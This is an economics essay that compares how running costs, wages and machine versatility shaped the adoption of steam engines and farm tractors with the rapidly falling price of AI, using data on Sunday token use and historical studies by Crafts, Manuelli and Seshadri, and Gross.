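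AI use drops on Sundays, which suggests that it still depends on people being at work. If agents ran day and night without supervision, about 14 per cent of token use would fall on a Sunday. Among businesses on Ramp, Sunday's share was 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5 per cent for ordinary card payments. Kharazian and his colleague Ryan Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most of the work. Some agents may have nothing to do while an office is closed, and the share could also have fallen because more ordinary firms started using AI in working hours. Still, if employees have to start each task, the number of tasks they can manage limits how much AI a firm uses, and a lower token price does little to raise that limit.

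This evidence doesn't show the jump across many occupations that a breakthrough would produce, but today's models also haven't become ten times cheaper overnight. The best test would be a large price cut across all providers that lasted at least a year. If the median firm still spent only about $16 per employee each month, researchers could count completed tasks to tell whether it was giving AI ten times as much work for the same money or paying for subscriptions its staff rarely used.

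## What steam engines and tractors show about running costs and adoption

AI has not yet had such a price cut, but historians have decades of figures on the cost and use of steam engines and farm tractors. If running cost determines how fast a technology spreads, use of these machines should have grown fastest when they were getting cheaper to run.

### Coal, cost and horsepower

Thomas Newcomen's 1712 steam engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. James Watt's design, patented in 1769, needed 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines needed about 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) compares these gains with the amount of power installed in Britain.

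| Year | Annual cost of one steam horsepower | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | £33.50 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | £20.40 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | £20.40 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1870 | £8.00 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | £4.00 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

The annual cost includes coal, labour, interest and depreciation for an engine in a cotton mill near Manchester. Mills did not yet use steam in 1760, so the first figure is for an engine at a mine. Coal use per horsepower fell 15-fold over the whole period, but the annual cost fell only about eightfold, because coal was just part of that cost.

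Most early engines pumped water out of coal mines. A ten-horsepower Newcomen engine running day and night burned more than three tons of coal a day, and carting that much coal even a few miles by road was expensive. At the mine, the owner paid nothing for transport and could burn small coal that nobody would buy. Most mills had a water wheel, which needed no fuel. An engine that was a bargain at a coal mine could therefore be far too expensive ten miles away. In the adoption rule, the very low price of fuel (*p*) at the mine made up for the engine's very poor efficiency (*γ*).

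Cheap coal later discouraged owners from buying better engines. Coal was very expensive in Cornwall, so engineers at the tin mines there were the first to use high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century. By the early 1830s, their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Mill owners in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, did not copy them.

Suppose a ten-horsepower engine runs for 4,000 hours a year and high pressure cuts its coal use from 12.5 to 5 pounds per horsepower-hour. That saves 134 tons a year, worth £134 if coal costs £1 a ton but only about £33 at a quarter of that price. If the high-pressure engine costs an extra £60 a year in interest and repairs, only an owner with expensive coal would gain by buying it. Reliable power also mattered more to the mills than saving fuel. High pressure became worthwhile for them only after the invention of a better boiler in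 the early 1840s.

Steamships show the effect of running cost most clearly. A steamship had to carry its own coal, which took up space that could hold cargo, so an inefficient engine could be profitable only on short routes. Marine engines burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early nineteenth century, 5 in the early 1850s and about 2.5 by 1870, when the longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, steamships could run profitably from Britain to California and the Far East. Cheap steel also helped by making hulls lighter, but steam still replaced sail in roughly the order expected from fuel use, starting with the short routes.

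The figures for engines on land fit this pattern less well. Steam horsepower grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, while the cost of steam power was falling. It then grew slightly faster until 1830, although the cost in Manchester had stopped falling. Between 1830 and 1870, the cost fell by more than half, but growth rose only to 6.5 per cent a year. Falling costs probably raised the pace, but steam would have spread for decades without them. An engine that already costs less than the alternative doesn't need to get any cheaper for more people to buy it, and the cotton industry was building new mills throughout the period.

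### When steam raised productivity

Crafts also estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. He counted both the extra steam power workers had and the fall in the cost of providing each horsepower.

Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker from steam engines on land grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and income from these engines made up 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 at constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of national output. Spread over 40 years, this adds another 0.05 points a year. The table gives the results for all uses of steam, in percentage points a year.

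| Period | Engines on land | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker peaked about a hundred years after Watt's patent. Even then, it was only 0.41 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 8.5 per cent over two decades. Crafts attributes the delay to the poor economics of low-pressure engines, which kept steam to about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital as late as 1830.

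Running cost is only part of the explanation, however. Railways supplied more than half of the peak contribution, so much of steam's effect came from a new use that required thousands of miles of track, rather than from replacing water wheels with something cheaper. The estimates also exclude indirect benefits, such as larger factories and more specialised trade. Crafts thinks these were probably greatest after 1850 too, so including them would raise the totals without changing the timing.

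Computers added more to productivity growth than steam did, even in the years when economists could not see their effect in the productivity statistics. By the same method, they added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. About 0.2 points of that may come from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but the rest is still more than steam added in its best period. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of computers so soon.

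### Why horses lasted into the 1940s

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors spread slowly until 1940 and then quickly, even though their inflation-adjusted price was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. Price alone therefore doesn't explain the slow start, and many economists concluded that something else, such as a lack of credit, had held farmers back.

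Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested whether the delay needs any such explanation. In their model, farmers can rent whatever they need, and every year they switch without hesitation to the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. Tractors still spread slowly in the model, because wages were low for most of the period and tractors were still getting better.

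Higher wages favour tractors because working with horses takes more labour. Suppose ploughing a field takes ten hours of labour and $10 of other costs with horses, or four hours and $16 with a tractor. At 75 cents an hour, horses cost $17.50 and the tractor costs $19. If the wage doubles to $1.50, horses cost $25 and the tractor costs $22, so the farmer should switch even though the tractor is no cheaper than before. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, just as tractors took over.

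The tractors also changed. Using the prices, sales and features of nearly every model sold between 1919 and 1955, Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that average quality more than doubled after 1920. A farmer who expects such improvement has a reason to wait, because better models will reduce the value of the tractor he buys today. If a tractor costs *P*, wears out at a rate *d* and could earn interest *r* for its owner as cash, and if the quality that a dollar buys improves at a rate *g*, the yearly cost of owning it is

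*P*[1 − (1 − *d*)/((1 + *r*)(1 + *g*))]

This simplified version leaves out fuel and repairs. For a $1,000 tractor with 10 per cent wear and 5 per cent interest, the yearly cost is $143 if tractors never improve and $221 if they improve by 10 per cent a year.

The model closely matches the actual spread of tractors, including the slow start and the later surge. It also reproduces much of the fall in farm employment, with a correlation of 0.73 with the data. Its land prices have a correlation of 0.67 with real ones. The model is less accurate for horses, which disappear faster after 1940 than they did on real farms.

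This success is less impressive than it sounds because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960. The real test is therefore how well the model fits the years in between. They also adjusted productivity each year so that the model matched actual total farm output, and they smoothed prices over five years, which they admit partly stands in for the cost of adjusting.

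Holding the model's inputs at their 1910 levels, one at a time, shows which ones affect the result. With wages fixed, the model predicts about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it predicts far too few in every decade. Fixing horse prices makes almost no difference, because buying the animals was a small part of the cost of working with them.

So slow adoption is not by itself evidence that buyers are slow to adapt. Today's firms may be sensible to wait if AI is still too unreliable or expensive for most of their work. But the model shows only that patient, well-informed farmers could have produced the observed path of tractor adoption. It does not rule out that some farmers lacked credit or information.

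### What a tractor could do

Early tractors could plough and help harvest grain, but they could not weed between rows of growing corn because their low frames and fixed wheels would have crushed the plants. Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, argues that these tractors could not have replaced horses on corn farms at any price.

Ford's Fordson, launched in 1917, had this limitation and made up about three quarters of American tractor sales by the early 1920s. International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had a high frame and adjustable wheels. The older type made up 96 per cent of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built between 1917 and 1928, but general-purpose models like the Farmall made up more than 85 per cent of those built between 1933 and 1940.

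Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for every percentage point of farmland planted with wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. A county with half its land in wheat gained about 20 points more than one with none. In the 1930s, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. These results held when Gross controlled for farm size, labour costs, mortgage debt and government aid.

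A lack of money probably doesn't explain why corn farms were slow to adopt tractors, either. By 1930, about 80 per cent of Midwestern farms had a car, but only 25 per cent had a tractor.

Even so, corn farmers bought some of the older tractors. In Iowa, in the heart of the corn region, 29 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1930 and 55 per cent in 1940. A limited machine can be worth buying for some farms and not for others. Suppose a farm keeps six horses, each costing $100 a year, and needs all six for ploughing but only four for cultivating corn. A tractor that only ploughs replaces two horses and saves $200, while one that does both jobs replaces all six and saves $600. If each tractor costs $400 a year, only the second is worth buying. Similarly, an AI system that does most of a job may save little if the employer still has to pay someone full-time to do the rest.

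By Gross's estimate, tractor adoption across the Midwest would have been about 26 per cent higher in 1930 if the early models had spread as fast in corn areas as in wheat areas. The delay also depended on decisions inside a few companies. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the Farmall, and only the firm's president saved it. Ford seems to have had no such project. Manufacturers may invest too little in versatility because much of the benefit goes to farmers and to firms that make attachments.

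Gross criticises Manuelli and Seshadri for describing tractor quality with a single national figure when a tractor's usefulness depended on the crop. If part of the improvement they measured came from tractors becoming able to work in corn, their "quality" includes some of what he calls scope. The two explanations also cover partly different periods. Rising wages can explain the surge of the 1940s, but they can't explain why wheat farms adopted tractors in the 1920s while corn farms mostly waited.

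### AI's price has fallen faster than any of these

In September 2026, Epoch AI published *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by David Roodman and Lynette Bye. Pplware gives the rates used in the report's comparison. The steam row is calculated from Crafts's figures without adjusting for inflation, and the last column assumes that each rate stays constant.

| Technology | Period | Fall in price each year | Time to fall tenfold |
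|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | 1760–1910 | 1.01-fold | 160 years |
| Household electricity (US) | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 47 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 16 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 5.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 3.8 years |
| AI at a fixed test score | since 2023 | 13-fold | 11 months |

Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the electricity series ends before solar power became cheap and that the computing series stops in 2001. AI's rate covers only three years, and test scores measure useful work less directly than horsepower does.

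A technology whose price falls faster does not necessarily spread faster or more widely. At these rates, electricity became about 50 times cheaper over 81 years, and DNA sequencing became about two million times cheaper over 24. Electricity reached almost every American home and workplace, while sequencing remains mostly a tool for laboratories and hospitals. Electricity had many more uses, and many were worth paying for at the early price.

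The rate at which costs fall determines how long cost alone can delay adoption. A task that is a hundred times too expensive becomes affordable after about 94 years at electricity's rate, 11 years at computing's and less than two at AI's. AI's price would fall as much in about ten months as the cost of steam power did between 1760 and 1910. If AI's price keeps falling this fast and, a decade from now, people still do a task that AI can do well, the price of compute is unlikely to be the reason.

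Tom's Hardware suggests that rapid price falls might also persuade buyers to wait. That motive could be strong for someone buying a machine. If the quality that a dollar buys improves 13-fold in a year, the formula for tractors puts the first-year cost of owning a $1,000 machine at $934. But a firm that pays for tokens can use today's model now and switch to a cheaper one next month, so by waiting it would only lose the savings it could have made in the meantime. The motive to wait applies mainly to things a firm can't take with it when it switches, such as software built around one model or its own chips.

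### Where the analogy holds

Every steam engine and tractor had to be built, and Watt's improvements to the steam engine did not make the engines already at work more powerful. A software improvement in AI lets suitable chips already in use do more work. New hardware still takes time to build, but it is being added much faster than steam engines were. British steam power took 40 years to grow about 12-fold after 1830. The world's capacity to run AI agents would grow by that much in less than two years at the 4.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates.

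Old machines also stay in use. In 1940, the wheat counties that had bought tractors early were still much more likely than corn counties to be using models made before 1930. AI customers don't have to wait for an old model to wear out, so in this respect Manuelli and Seshadri's assumption that anyone can rent the latest equipment describes AI better than it describes tractors.

The need for complementary equipment does carry over to AI. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, long steamship routes needed cheap steel, and electric motors needed new factory layouts. By 1940, more than half of Iowa farms had a tractor, but at most about a tenth used mechanical corn harvesters, which needed a tractor to pull them. AI may need similar changes in software, record-keeping and management. Copying a model doesn't produce these changes, though AI could write some of the software.

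Reliability probably affects adoption too. Lancashire's mill owners rejected an engine that would have saved coal, partly because they needed steady power. An employer may likewise keep an expensive model, or a person, when a cheaper model makes mistakes that are hard to catch.

Gross's finding about scope applies mainly to AI that is not yet general. A general system would be more like the Farmall than the Fordson, although it might still leave some work that only people can do. AI developers are also trying hard to build a general system, while tractor companies made only a limited effort to make their machines versatile.

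The analogy between tractors and AI is weakest for wages. Tractors replaced horses but still needed drivers, and displaced farm workers could find jobs in cities. The number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6 million in 1960 while farm wages rose, and the higher wages made tractors more attractive. General AI could compete with people in most occupations at once, so wages might fall, making AI less attractive compared with human workers.

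By the adoption rule, halving the wage halves the amount of compute a firm will pay for. If the price of AI fell 13-fold a year, it would offset the lower wage in only about three months. Tractors improved so slowly that the fall in farm wages after 1930 could delay their adoption for years.
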